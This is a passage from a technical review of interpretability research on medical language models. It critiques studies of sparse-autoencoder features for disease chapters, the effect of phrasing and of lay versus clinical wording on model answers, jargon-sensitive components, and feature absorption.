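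score = h · v_C / ‖v_C‖

The dictionaries were trained on the activations of single tokens, but the formula applies them to the average activation over a whole note. A feature that fires strongly on one decisive sentence may disappear in the average, while a feature for words that recur on every page will remain.

### How well features separate the notes

For each chapter and layer, Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for the single feature that best separated the chapter's notes from all others. At the best layer, these features had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A logistic probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. The researchers treat this score as the ceiling for any linear method.

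In the best cases, one feature out of tens of thousands does almost as well as the full probe. The gap is much larger for some Gemma models, possibly because the Gemma dictionaries have only a quarter as many features as the smallest Qwen ones.

Lucky feature selection explains little of this. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the AUC was 0.885 on the notes used to select the features and 0.877 on notes from other patients. However, the researchers did not run the same search on random directions, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that the best random directions can do almost as well as a trained feature.

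The AUC was also nearly the same at every depth, starting with the earliest layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a consistent circuit that carries the chapter through the whole network. There is a simpler explanation for the early part. Before the first layer, a token's activation is just an entry in a fixed table, the same for every occurrence of that token. The average over a note is then

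h = (1/T) Σ n_w e_w

where T is the number of tokens in the note, n_w is how often token w occurs, and e_w is its table entry. Any score along a direction in this space is a weighted word count. The first layers add some context, so their activations are only approximately of this form. But if notes are almost as easy to separate there as in the middle of the network, word counts probably carry most of the information that the task needs.

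Features can change from layer to layer even when the AUC stays level. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examined a model trained on sequences of medical codes instead of sentences. At layer 0, 45.7% of its features fired on only one type of token. By layer 6, the average feature fired on about 30 types, though most features still fired mainly on one broad category, such as laboratory tests or diagnoses. Features in the language models may also shift from detecting words to representing broader concepts, but an AUC for disease chapters would not reveal this if both kinds of feature separate the notes equally well.

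### The firing test

Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten features with the highest AUC for each ICD chapter and counted how many fired on five kinds of text: full notes from the chapter, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", the chapter's title, full notes from the adjacent chapter, and fifteen short sentences about geography, sports and food. The following averages over the seventeen chapters are for the Qwen models. The researchers report the same general pattern for Gemma but give no numbers.

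| Kind of text | Qwen3-8B-Base | II-Medical-8B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Bare diagnosis | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Chapter title | not reported | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Full notes from the adjacent chapter | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Non-clinical sentences | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

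The researchers base their argument mainly on the drop from ten features to between two and three. They reason that if the features detected disease names, the name alone should activate them, so the features must depend on the clinical narrative around the name.

But a feature has far fewer chances to fire on a short label than on a full note. If a feature responds to a word that makes up one in every 500 tokens of cardiac notes, it has a 98% chance of firing at least once in a note of 2,000 tokens and less than a 1% chance in a label of four. A feature that responds only to the drug name "furosemide" would therefore fire on many heart-failure notes but not on the label "congestive heart failure".

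The notes from adjacent chapters are a better comparison because they have a similar length and the same style. On average, only 0.3 to 0.6 of the ten features fired on them, so neither length nor the general language of hospital notes can explain the results. This finding also counts against the idea that the features are simple word detectors that fire at every mention of a heart drug. Many patients with lung disease take heart drugs, so such detectors would fire on many respiratory notes. The features seem to fire only when a note contains more cardiac vocabulary than that or when the patient's main problem is the heart.

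The test cannot show whether the features respond to a patient's condition or to medical words, because notes from different chapters also use different words. Cardiac notes mention catheters, stents and troponin values, while respiratory notes mention inhalers, oxygen and bronchoscopy. Adjacent chapters are also not always medically similar. In the ICD-9, for example, diseases of the blood come right before mental disorders.

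A diagnosis label of only a few words also activated at least four times as many features as an entire note from the adjacent chapter. This result fits the researchers' conclusion poorly. The label describes no patient or clinical situation, so at least some of the features respond to the words.

The value of 10.0 for full notes is doubtful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that all ten features fire on these notes by construction, because they chose the features with the highest AUC, but a high AUC does not guarantee this. If a feature fired on every note from its own chapter, its AUC would be at least as high as the share of other notes on which it does not fire. With a share of 95%, the AUC would be at least 0.95, but the best features reached only 0.80 to 0.92. These features must therefore miss some notes from their own chapter or fire on far more notes from the other chapters than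 from the adjacent one. For example, a feature that fires on 75% of its own notes and 5% of the others would have an AUC of about 0.85. The real drop from full notes to labels may therefore be smaller than the one in the table.

The paper's list of chapters contains errors that could also affect the test. ICD-9 codes 390 to 459 cover circulatory diseases, but the list assigns them to the sense organs. Every later name is attached to the wrong range too, so the injury codes appear under "Symptoms and Ill-Defined Conditions". The note counts add up to 9,217 instead of 8,617. These may just be printing errors. But if the researchers sorted the notes by these ranges, eleven groups would have the wrong title. The features for respiratory notes, for example, would have been tested against "Diseases of the Circulatory System". The AUCs would still be valid because the groups would still be real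 chapters, but the chapter-title results would be meaningless for those eleven groups.

### How far word counts can go

A direct way to test the vocabulary explanation is to train a classifier on word counts from the same notes and compare its AUC with the features' AUC. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this comparison. The classifier's task would be easier because the notes still contain their discharge diagnosis.

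Evidence from another hospital suggests that word counts would do well. In *Artificial Intelligence Learning Semantics via External Resources for Classifying Diagnosis Codes*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2017) predicted the diagnosis-code chapters of 103,390 discharge notes from a Taipei hospital. They counted words, phrases of two to five words, and categories from SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that groups synonyms. A linear classifier trained on these counts had a mean AUC of 0.957 across 21 chapters. A neural network that used word vectors raised this only to 0.970.

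Both figures are higher than the 0.90 to 0.93 reached by probes on language-model activations, but the studies differ too much to rank their results. Lin and colleagues had about twenty times as many training notes, used a newer edition of the ICD, and predicted all codes assigned to a patient instead of only the primary one. Their result still shows that a classifier can separate disease chapters very well without any representation of the patient's situation.

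*A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (2021) includes a similar comparison for 19 disease categories. Word counts weighted toward distinctive words gave an F1 of 0.662 to 0.682, and a neural network that processes the words in order gave 0.682 to 0.701, so word order and context added only about 0.02.

This does not mean that language models store diseases as word counts. It means that sorting discharge summaries by chapter is too easy a task to reveal how they store them. A harder test would use texts in which the condition and the vocabulary disagree, such as these invented ones:

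| Invented text | Patient has a heart attack | Contains "MI" | Contains other cardiac words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crushing pain in the left arm, troponin rising, stent placed." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Admitted with pneumonia. Father had an MI at 50." | No | Yes | No |
| "Troponin normal, MI excluded. Likely panic attack." | No | Yes | Yes |

A feature for the patient's condition should fire only on the first text. A detector for the abbreviation would fire on the second and third, and a detector for other cardiac words would fire on the first and third. Chapter directions are poorly suited to such distinctions because they average over whole notes, and a single "excluded" hardly changes the average of a long note.

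Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied their directions to questions written by patients. The directions still separated the chapters, though less well. Hospital jargon alone would not explain this separation, but patients also name drugs, body parts and diseases, so the directions may still be responding to medical words.

### Strong features for words, weak ones for context

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) examined the difference between words and context more directly in *Understanding clinical reasoning variability in medical large language models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two medical models, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 70B, using a billion tokens from 50,000 MIMIC-IV notes. In MedGemma, features with high activation strengths encoded which word was present, while those with low strengths encoded its meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread the information evenly,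 without this division.

The finding for MedGemma matters for chapter directions because the formula weights each feature by its difference in strength. For example, a feature for the word "catheterization" might rise from 2 in other notes to 12 in circulatory notes, while a feature for a failing heart rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Both are six times as strong in circulatory notes, but the word feature contributes ten times as much to the direction. If strong features mostly encode words, a direction built this way will mostly reflect words, even if the dictionary also contains features for the patient's condition.

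The AUC of a single feature does not have this bias, because it depends only on how the notes rank, not on the size of the values. A weak contextual feature could therefore be among the best for a chapter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also studied the same MedGemma model, but they used a dictionary trained on Gemma 3, the model it was built from. Modi and colleagues trained their dictionary on hospital notes, so the division between strong and weak features may not be the same in both dictionaries.

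Modi and colleagues also tested how stable the models' answers were. They made 355 systematic changes to cancer cases that physicians had checked, and asked the two medical models and GPT-5 to identify the cancer's stage, or how far it had spread. Changing only the format of the prompt could shift accuracy by more than 50%. The models also sometimes named a definite stage when the case did not contain enough information to determine one.

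If a representation of the patient's condition fully determined the answer, such shifts would not occur. The models may still have one and fail to use it consistently, so this result is stronger evidence about their answers than about their features. It does show that a medical model can be highly sensitive to aspects of a text that have nothing to do with the patient.

### A feature that follows the phrasing of a question

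In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) connected this sensitivity to wording with a particular feature. They tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays, using 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and a second model kept only those that should have the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. Rewording a question flipped the answer 3% to 37% of the time, depending on the model and the X-ray collection.

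The models handled medical synonyms fairly well but had more trouble with changes in ordinary phrasing. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", flipped only 6 to 8% of answers. Rewording the question about a finding, for example from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", flipped 25 to 35%.

For the internal analysis, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips from MedGemma 4B and compared its features for the original question and the paraphrase. Their paper mistakenly states that this model is built on Gemma 2. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes MedGemma as a collection of Gemma 3 variants, and the dictionary the researchers list comes from Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3. The dictionary therefore matches the model MedGemma was built on, but not MedGemma itself.

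One feature in layer 17, number 3818, often changed more than almost any other. Its strength was 280 to 386 for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for casual ones such as "Can you see X?". The researchers conclude that it responds to the formality of a question and not to particular words. They support this with four further questions:

| Question | Strength of feature 3818 |
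|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

The first pair shows that the word "evidence" is not enough to activate the feature strongly. But in these four questions and all the other phrasings for which the paper gives strengths, the value is high if the question begins with "Is" and low if it does not. We therefore cannot tell from the four questions whether the feature responds to formality or simply to the opening word. Testing formal questions that begin differently, such as "Does the radiograph demonstrate cardiomegaly?", would help to distinguish the two.

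Whatever the feature detects, it has little to do with the disease. To measure its influence, the researchers removed the change in this feature from the paraphrase's activation,

x_patched = x_paraphrase − (f_paraphrase − f_original) d

where f is the feature's strength and d its direction. On average, this undid 45% of the shift in the model's preference for yes over no, and it reversed 23 of the 158 flips completely. The average was similar for all types of findings, from 40% for collapsed lung tissue to 48% for an enlarged heart.

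Setting the feature to zero for every question lowered the flip rate on one set of X-rays from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing another feature of similar strength left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%. Elsewhere, the paper gives a flip rate of only 6.7% for the same model and X-ray collection, at least partly because it sometimes counts individual paraphrases and sometimes counts questions with any changed answer. The relative reduction of 31% is therefore more informative than the rates.

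The low flip rate for synonyms may mean that the models represent "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as the same condition, or that their answers depend little on the X-ray. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image, MedGemma 4B gave the same answer in 66% of cases, and the 27B version in 85%. A model that usually answers "no" to questions about a collapsed lung, whatever the image shows, will also be consistent across synonyms. Comparing the features for both terms on the same X-ray would be more informative, but the paper reports this only for flipped answers, where the phrasing usually changed as well.

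## How do models tell clinical language from lay talk about health?

Feature 3818 in MedGemma 4B followed the phrasing of a question, but a doctor's note and a patient's message about the same illness also differ in their vocabulary, their purpose and the details they include. A model might represent these differences separately, or it might have a single feature for anything that resembles a hospital note.

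### Condition, wording and setting

A text about health has a condition, a wording and a setting. Each can change while the other two stay the same, as in these invented examples:

| Invented text | Condition | Wording | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Admitted with acute myocardial infarction." | Heart attack | Technical | Hospital chart |
| "Wife says he had a heart attack last night." | Heart attack | Lay | Hospital chart |
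| "My letter says myocardial infarction. Can I fly?" | Heart attack | Technical | Patient's question |
| "Can I fly after a heart attack?" | Heart attack | Lay | Patient's question |
| "I walk every day so I never get a heart attack." | None | Lay | Wellness talk |

Most hospital notes resemble the first text and most patients' messages resemble the fourth, so comparing notes with messages varies both the wording and the setting at once.

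Patients often mix technical terms with lay language. Seiffe, Marten and colleagues (2020), in *From Witch's Shot to Music Making Bones*, studied 4,000 texts from a German patient forum about kidney and digestive problems. Two medical students marked 4,727 lay expressions and 1,745 technical terms, so more than a quarter of the marked expressions were technical. The researchers note that people with a chronic illness are often well informed and pick up technical terms and abbreviations.

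Technical words are also hard to define. Seiffe and colleagues considered two definitions and found neither fully satisfactory. Under the first, technical terms are those that physicians use and lay terms are those that patients easily understand, so "cancer" is both. The second defines technical terms as those with Latin or Greek roots, which includes "hallucination", although most people know the word.

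Some lay phrases also can't be translated into clinical terms without changing their meaning. A patient's rough description, "problems with passing water", might correspond to "dysuria", but that term names a pathological state. Choosing it is a small step towards a diagnosis, which Seiffe and colleagues wanted their annotators to avoid.

Researchers can use the Consumer Health Vocabulary, part of the UMLS, to match some single medical terms to lay ones. But patients often paraphrase instead of using a fixed term. In *Am I eligible?*, Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2025) rewrote 50 medical profiles in patients' language, turning "hearing loss", for example, into "I could not hear as well as I used to". They found that lay glossaries often lacked specific terms.

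### A test with four kinds of text

To find out whether a feature responds to medical content, to technical wording or to a combination of the two, a researcher needs at least four kinds of text. Here is one invented example of each:

| | Technical wording | Lay wording |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | "Acute myocardial infarction with elevated troponin." | "He had a heart attack, and a blood test showed the damage." |
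| Other | "Seized brake caliper with rotor scoring." | "The brake got stuck and scratched the disc." |

Let MT, ML, OT and OL be a feature's mean activation on many medical-technical, medical-lay, other-technical and other-lay texts. Three differences then summarise its behaviour:

content effect = (MT + ML)/2 − (OT + OL)/2

register effect = (MT + OT)/2 − (ML + OL)/2

interaction = (MT − ML) − (OT − OL)

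The content effect measures how much stronger the feature is on medical texts, averaged over both wordings. The register effect measures how much stronger it is on technical texts, averaged over both topics. The interaction measures how much more the technical wording matters in medicine than elsewhere. Invented activations for three features give these results:

| Invented feature | MT | ML | OT | OL | Content effect | Register effect | Interaction |
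|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical content only | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Jargon in general | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Clinical medicine in particular | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

The third feature shows why the interaction is necessary. It does not respond to jargon about brakes and barely responds to a patient's account of a heart attack, but its content effect of 4.5 and register effect of 3.5 alone suggest that it responds partly to medicine and partly to jargon. A feature for the way patients talk about their health would have an interaction of the opposite sign (−7 for activations of 0, 7, 0 and 0).

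Comparing only two of the four groups can hide these differences. Contrasting hospital notes with everyday web text gives MT − OL, where the three features score 8, 6 and 8, so all of them look medical. Fraile Navarro and colleagues selected features for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B by contrasting conversational triage cases with everyday requests for advice, which corresponds to ML − OL. The three features would score 8, 0 and 1 on this contrast. It excludes jargon detectors well, but it would also miss a feature for clinical language.

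The threshold inside a feature can also create an interaction. Suppose medical content adds 4 units to a feature's input and technical wording adds another 4. The input is then 8 for text with both, 4 for text with only one, and 0 for text with neither, so the two effects add without interacting. If the feature only fires above 5, as a JumpReLU feature might, its activation is 8 for text with both and 0 for the rest, and the interaction is 8. A large interaction therefore describes the feature correctly but does not prove that the model treats clinical language as a separate concept. Measuring the activation along the feature's direction, without the threshold, would help show whether it does.

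Clinical and lay texts should be matched for length, because lay versions tend to be longer, which gives a feature more chances to reach a high peak. In the profiles of Aguiar and colleagues, the average length rose from 98 words to 116 in the lay versions. The effect of setting needs to be tested separately, for example by placing the same technical sentence in a chart and in a patient's question. Wellness talk should also form a separate group, because averaging it with messages from sick people would hide a feature that fires only when someone is ill.

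Suitable pairs of medical and patient texts already exist, though they are imperfect. Aguiar and colleagues added fear and worry to their patient versions because real patients often express them. They also replaced "ALS", a fatal nerve disease, with "sclerosis", which many readers would take for multiple sclerosis. The patient versions still contained an average of 21 terms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), compared with 25 in the originals, so the wording changed less than readers might expect from the labels "medical" and "patient".

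The main studies of medical features, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues and by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, do not include the four-text test. They also do not report its medical half, which compares how strongly the same features fire on matched technical and lay versions of a medical text. The available evidence is less direct and concerns larger parts of the model, directions for whole disease chapters, or only the model's answers.

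### Which parts of a model respond to jargon

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, and UltraMedical, a version with extra medical training, handle medical terms. The terms come from README, a dataset of words in hospital notes that experts marked as hard for people with at most a seventh-grade education. Each entry contains the term, its surrounding text, a UMLS definition and a lay definition. Keng and Sun did not use the lay definitions, which would provide another source of matched pairs.

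They built two tasks:

- **Choosing a definition.** The model receives a term with its context and picks the right definition from five. The four wrong ones are the most similar definitions that are not near-duplicates. For "aorta", for example, they describe other large blood vessels. Guessing gives 20%.
- **Spotting jargon.** The model receives a term with its context and answers whether a layperson would probably not understand it. Half of the terms count as jargon, so guessing gives 50%.

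The general model did better on both:

| Model | Choosing a definition | Spotting jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.1% | 58.8% |
| UltraMedical | 74.1% | 53.1% |

The difference on definitions is small, and it shrank to 0.3 points when the prompt no longer described the model as a clinical assistant. The difference on jargon is clearer. The two models gave different answers for 565 of the 2,990 test terms. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 of these, and in all but one case it had called an ordinary term jargon. The general model was wrong on the other 197, and in all but one case it had missed real jargon.

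In 563 of the 565 disagreements, UltraMedical answered "jargon" and the general model did not. UltraMedical seems to apply a lower threshold to the same sort of evidence. It labeled "vaccination" and "elevated" as jargon, while the general model missed "dressings" and "compression", everyday words with a special meaning in a surgical note.

Keng and Sun suspect that UltraMedical relies more on the clinical context than on the term itself. The task cannot confirm this because all the terms come from hospital notes, so the context never changes. A better test would be to ask about "elevated" once in a chart and once in a news report. Alternatively, the model may have a general tendency to answer "yes", which meant jargon in every version of the prompt that the researchers tried.

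To look inside the models, Keng and Sun divided each into 1,056 components: 1,024 attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and 32 MLP blocks, which process each token separately. All of them add their output to the residual stream. The model's score for each answer is therefore approximately a sum,

scores = Σ wⱼ (U · Cⱼ)

where Cⱼ is the normalised output of component j, U contains the directions that raise the score of each answer letter, and wⱼ is a weight that is normally 1. If a head adds 2 to the score for "yes" and 0.5 to the score for "no", it would answer "yes" on its own. The researchers could thus compute an accuracy for every component.

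On the definition task, the same four components ranked at or near the top in both models. The best head alone reached 75.5% accuracy, almost as high as the complete general model. Keng and Sun then removed components from the running model, which also eliminates their influence on later layers. Without the 20 best components, both models fell to chance, while removing random components reduced accuracy more gradually. One head in layer 17 was particularly important. Removing it alone lowered accuracy by 6.5 points in the general model and 7.3 in UltraMedical.

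On the jargon task, removing the best components hurt performance only slightly more than removing random ones. The researchers conclude that the ability to spot jargon is spread over many components. However, the general model started only 8.8 points above chance and UltraMedical only 3.1, so no removal could have caused a large drop.

They also adjusted the weights wⱼ on a separate set of terms, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This raised UltraMedical's accuracy at spotting jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half of the gap with the general model, whose own accuracy fell by one point. The adjustment almost switched off one head and one MLP block that had pushed strongly towards "jargon" and are also among the best components for choosing definitions. Extra medical training thus seems to have amplified existing parts of the model, at least in their direct effect on the answer.

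#### Medical jargon and jargon in general

Keng and Sun also looked for components that respond to jargon from any field. They built a second jargon task from abstracts in materials science and used ordinary yes-or-no questions about short texts as a control. Nine components of the general model ranked among the 50 best on both jargon tasks but not on the control. If the three rankings were unrelated, about two components would do so by chance.

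Despite the overlap, the effect in medicine is weak. The strongest of the nine components, a head in layer 20, reached 76.9% for materials science, 56.2% for medicine and 50.5% on the control. Keng and Sun call such components "partially domain-agnostic", but this head's score for medicine is only about six points above guessing.

The materials-science task may also measure something other than jargon. It counts terms as jargon if annotators marked them as materials, properties or methods. The other terms were scientific words that a language model rated as fairly technical, and the model's instructions gave "stochastic" and "eigenvector" as examples. Most laypeople would not understand these words either, so a component could do well on the task by recognising the names of materials, without distinguishing expert language from plain language.

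The medical labels have a similar weakness. Experts had marked every term in the dataset as hard, and Keng and Sun moved a term to the ordinary group if its medical definition closely resembled a Wiktionary definition without a technical tag. This works for "tablet", but a specialised word whose Wiktionary entry lacks the tag would end up in the wrong group. Some of the errors on this task may therefore come from incorrect labels.

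Even with perfect labels, the method would not isolate features, because a single head can carry many features and one feature can receive contributions from many heads. The sum also counts only direct effects on the answer. If an early head marked a word as technical and a later head used that mark, the sum would attribute the effect entirely to the later head. The study shows that a model can contain parts that matter greatly for the meaning of medical terms, but not whether the model has a direction for clinical language.

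### From hospital notes to patients' questions

The chapter directions of Vaidyanathan and colleagues also separate texts from a collection of patient questions, though less well than hospital notes. The researchers applied the directions without refitting them and measured how much of the separation above chance remained:

retention = (AUC on new texts − 0.5) / (AUC on hospital notes − 0.5)

They report results for the five Qwen-family models:

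| Model | AUC on hospital notes | AUC on new texts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.868 | 0.815 | 86% |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.691 | 0.646 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.845 | 0.756 | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.823 | 0.709 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.792 | 0.630 | 45% |

All five results are far better than those with shuffled labels, so some of what the directions capture is not specific to discharge summaries. Most of the separation remains in Qwen3.5-27B, but less than half remains in Qwen3-8B-Base.

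The retention percentages can mislead if read alone. II-Medical-8B retains 76%, more than Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, but it separates the new texts less well. Its percentage is high mainly because its direction was already poor on hospital notes.

It is also unclear how closely the new texts resemble patients' own writing. The paper describes them once as "patient-question text" and once as "note excerpts from a patient-question corpus", without naming the corpus. If clinicians wrote the excerpts, much of the technical wording may have stayed despite the new setting. The paper does not explain how the new texts were assigned chapter labels. Since the texts differ from the notes in length as well, the loss of separation cannot be attributed to wording alone.

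The AUC can be the same for hospital notes and patients' questions even if register shifts the scores. Suppose heart texts score 8 and other texts 2 in hospital notes, but 4 and −2 in patients' questions. The AUC is the same because heart texts always score higher than other texts within each setting. But all the patients' texts score 4 units lower, so a threshold of 5 for flagging heart texts would catch the notes and miss every question. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report only the AUCs for this test. The average scores in each setting would show whether such a shift occurs.

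### The same case in a patient's voice

Several studies have compared how well models answer when the same case is written in clinical and in lay language. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used 1,000 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. A language model retold each case in three voices: one clinical and two of patients, the first shaped by money and work worries and the second by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. An automated check confirmed that the retellings kept every original fact, and three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample of 300.

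Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the first patient voice and 53.1% for the second. All twelve models did worse on both patient voices, and the drop was not detectably smaller for larger models.

In one case, a patient has Pick's disease, a form of dementia. The clinical version states that the patient has no hallucinations. In the traditional-voice version, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of eleven models chose Pick's disease for the clinical version, but for the traditional-voice version, eight of eleven chose Lewy body dementia, in which visual hallucinations are typical. The models seem to have treated the denial as a sign of hallucinations.

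Singh and colleagues measured only the models' answers. Their results fit at least two explanations of what happens inside the models. Lay wording might activate the relevant medical features less, as with the invented feature whose activation falls from 8 to 1. Or the features might activate just as strongly, but the rest of the patient's story might interfere with how the model uses them.

One result suggests that weak activation is not the whole explanation. In 84 cases, the retelling in the first patient voice also included the complete original case word for word. The models therefore had every clinical term available, but they were still 6.8 points less accurate than with the clinical voice. These cases were not a random sample, because the retelling model had added the original text by mistake.

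The gap also shrank when Singh and colleagues had eleven of the models rewrite each story as a clinical case and then answer from the rewritten version alone. It fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patient voices rose by 3.9 points. Instructing the models to ignore how the patient speaks reduced the gap by only 14%. The models could thus convert much of the lay language into clinical language, but this ability did not help them when they answered directly.

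Rewriting also introduced errors. About a third of the rewritten patient stories gave an exact age that was not in the original. The rewrites lost more facts from the patient voices than from the clinical one, which seems to account for most of the remaining gap.

The researchers do not attribute the gap to voice alone. The patient versions averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical version. They used the first person, and the model that wrote them ran at a higher temperature, which makes output more varied. Most also added details that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. The gap did not grow with story length or the number of added details, but isolating the effect of wording would require clinical and lay versions produced under the same settings.

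Other comparisons found smaller differences. Aguiar and colleagues asked four open models whether patients qualified for clinical trials. Depending on the model and prompt, F1 ranged from 64.7 to 73.1 with medical language and from 56.5 to 71.8 with patient language, and the best model's score fell very little. The profiles rewritten in patient language were only slightly longer than the originals, which may be one reason the differences were smaller.

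The triage cases of Fraile Navarro and colleagues show almost no difference. When the models had to pick one of four answers, they were right on this many of the 60 cases:

| Model | Structured summary | Conversational description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 45 |

A loss of ten points would be six cases, so a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect. The tasks also differ, and choosing how soon someone should see a doctor may depend less on exact terms than choosing between two rare diseases. The three studies suggest that lay language can reduce accuracy considerably, but that the size of the loss depends on the task and on what else changes with the wording.

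The triage study also came closest to comparing features directly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran both the structured and the conversational prompts through sparse autoencoders, but they compared features only between answer formats within each style. In both styles, the medical features changed less than random ones when the answer format changed. This does not show whether the features fire as strongly on a structured summary as on a patient's description. A feature that stayed at zero under both answer formats would count as perfectly stable.

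The cases and code are public, so other researchers could make the missing comparison. They would first have to check that the two versions of each case contain the same facts, since the paper confirms identical clinical text only between answer formats. The retellings by Singh and colleagues are also public and would provide a much larger sample. In the dementia case, for example, researchers could check whether a feature for hallucinations fires more strongly on the sentence about phantoms than on "no hallucinations".

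### Does the model estimate the user's expertise?

A model might also represent how much the user knows about medicine. Someone who asks "Is apixaban safe with an eGFR of 25?" probably has medical training or long experience of kidney disease, while someone who asks "Can I take blood thinners with bad kidneys?" may have neither. A chatbot could use this estimate to decide how technical to make its answer.

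A model's estimate of a user's expertise should persist when the user's wording changes. If a nurse asks a technical question and then one in plain words, a feature for technical wording should switch off, but the estimate of expertise should remain high. Researchers could train a probe for expertise on conversations in which users state their profession, then test it on conversations in which only their questions indicate it. The test would check whether the probe is only detecting words such as "nurse".

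Steering could show whether the model uses its estimate of the user's expertise. If it does, steering along the probe's direction should make the answers harder or easier to read without changing the medical advice. If the advice changes too, the direction encodes more than reading level. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Fraile Navarro and colleagues, and Keng and Sun did not test for such an estimate or test steering towards plainer language.

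The closest evidence is about the role assigned to the model, not the user's role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues told Qwen3-8B-Base to act as a specialist and measured its score along the direction for the patient's disease chapter. Naming a random medical specialty barely changed the score (−0.08 compared with no role), while naming the matching specialty raised it by 1.30 over the random one. So a clinical-sounding role is not enough to activate the chapter direction. But the name of the matching specialty, such as "cardiologist", is closely related to the words in the notes, so the increase could come from that word rather than from a representation of what a specialist knows.

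## How finely do the features divide up medicine?

A feature for heart disease in general, one for heart attacks and one for the word "cardiac" could all fire on the same hospital note. They differ in granularity, which is how broad or narrow the represented concept is. Researchers have reported medical features at every level from the whole field down to a piece of a word:

| Level | Reported example | Model | Source |
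|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine as a whole | Features that fire on most triage cases and few everyday requests | Gemma 3 12B | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Field or organ system | Immunology | Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues |
| Disease | Infectious mononucleosis | Gemma 2 | O'Neill and colleagues |
| Attribute of a disease or test | Specificity of a diagnostic test | Gemma 2 | O'Neill and colleagues |
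| Word or piece of a word | "lapse", as in "prolapse" | Gemma 2 | O'Neill and colleagues |

These may not be the levels at which the models organise medicine, because the method partly determines what researchers find. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a contrast rule that can only select features for medicine as a whole, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used labels that can only pick out disease chapters. The size of a dictionary, its training text and the wording of automatic descriptions also affect the result.

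### When a broad feature splits or develops gaps

As a dictionary grows, several narrower features may replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified and named a related problem, feature absorption, in which the broad feature remains but stops firing where a narrower feature has taken over part of its role.

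Lung disease can illustrate both. The following dictionaries are invented:

| Invented dictionary | Active on a text about asthma | Active on a text about pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Lung disease | Lung disease |
| Split | Asthma | Pneumonia |
| Hierarchical | Lung disease, asthma | Lung disease, pneumonia |
| Absorbed | Lung disease | Pneumonia |

A doctor would probably find the hierarchical dictionary the most natural, but training discourages it. Suppose the model represents lung disease with a direction u and adds a direction p when the disease is pneumonia, so the activation for pneumonia is u + p. The hierarchical dictionary rebuilds this activation from two features, with directions u and p, while the absorbed dictionary uses one feature with direction u + p. Both rebuild it exactly, so an objective that penalises every active feature favours absorption.

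Splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher who wants to detect lung disease can combine the asthma and pneumonia features. Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature looks correct on all the texts that activate it. Suppose 40 of 100 notes about lung disease concern pneumonia. If the broad feature fires on the other 60 and on no unrelated notes, its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A probe that measures activation along u would have an AUC of 1.0, because u is present in all 100 notes and absent from the unrelated ones. In this example the model represents lung disease perfectly, and the dictionary causes the entire difference in AUC.

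Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption with four artificial features. When the four occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder recovered each one. The researchers then made one feature occur only when a second, more common feature was also present. After training, the unit for the common feature no longer fired when the rarer one was present.

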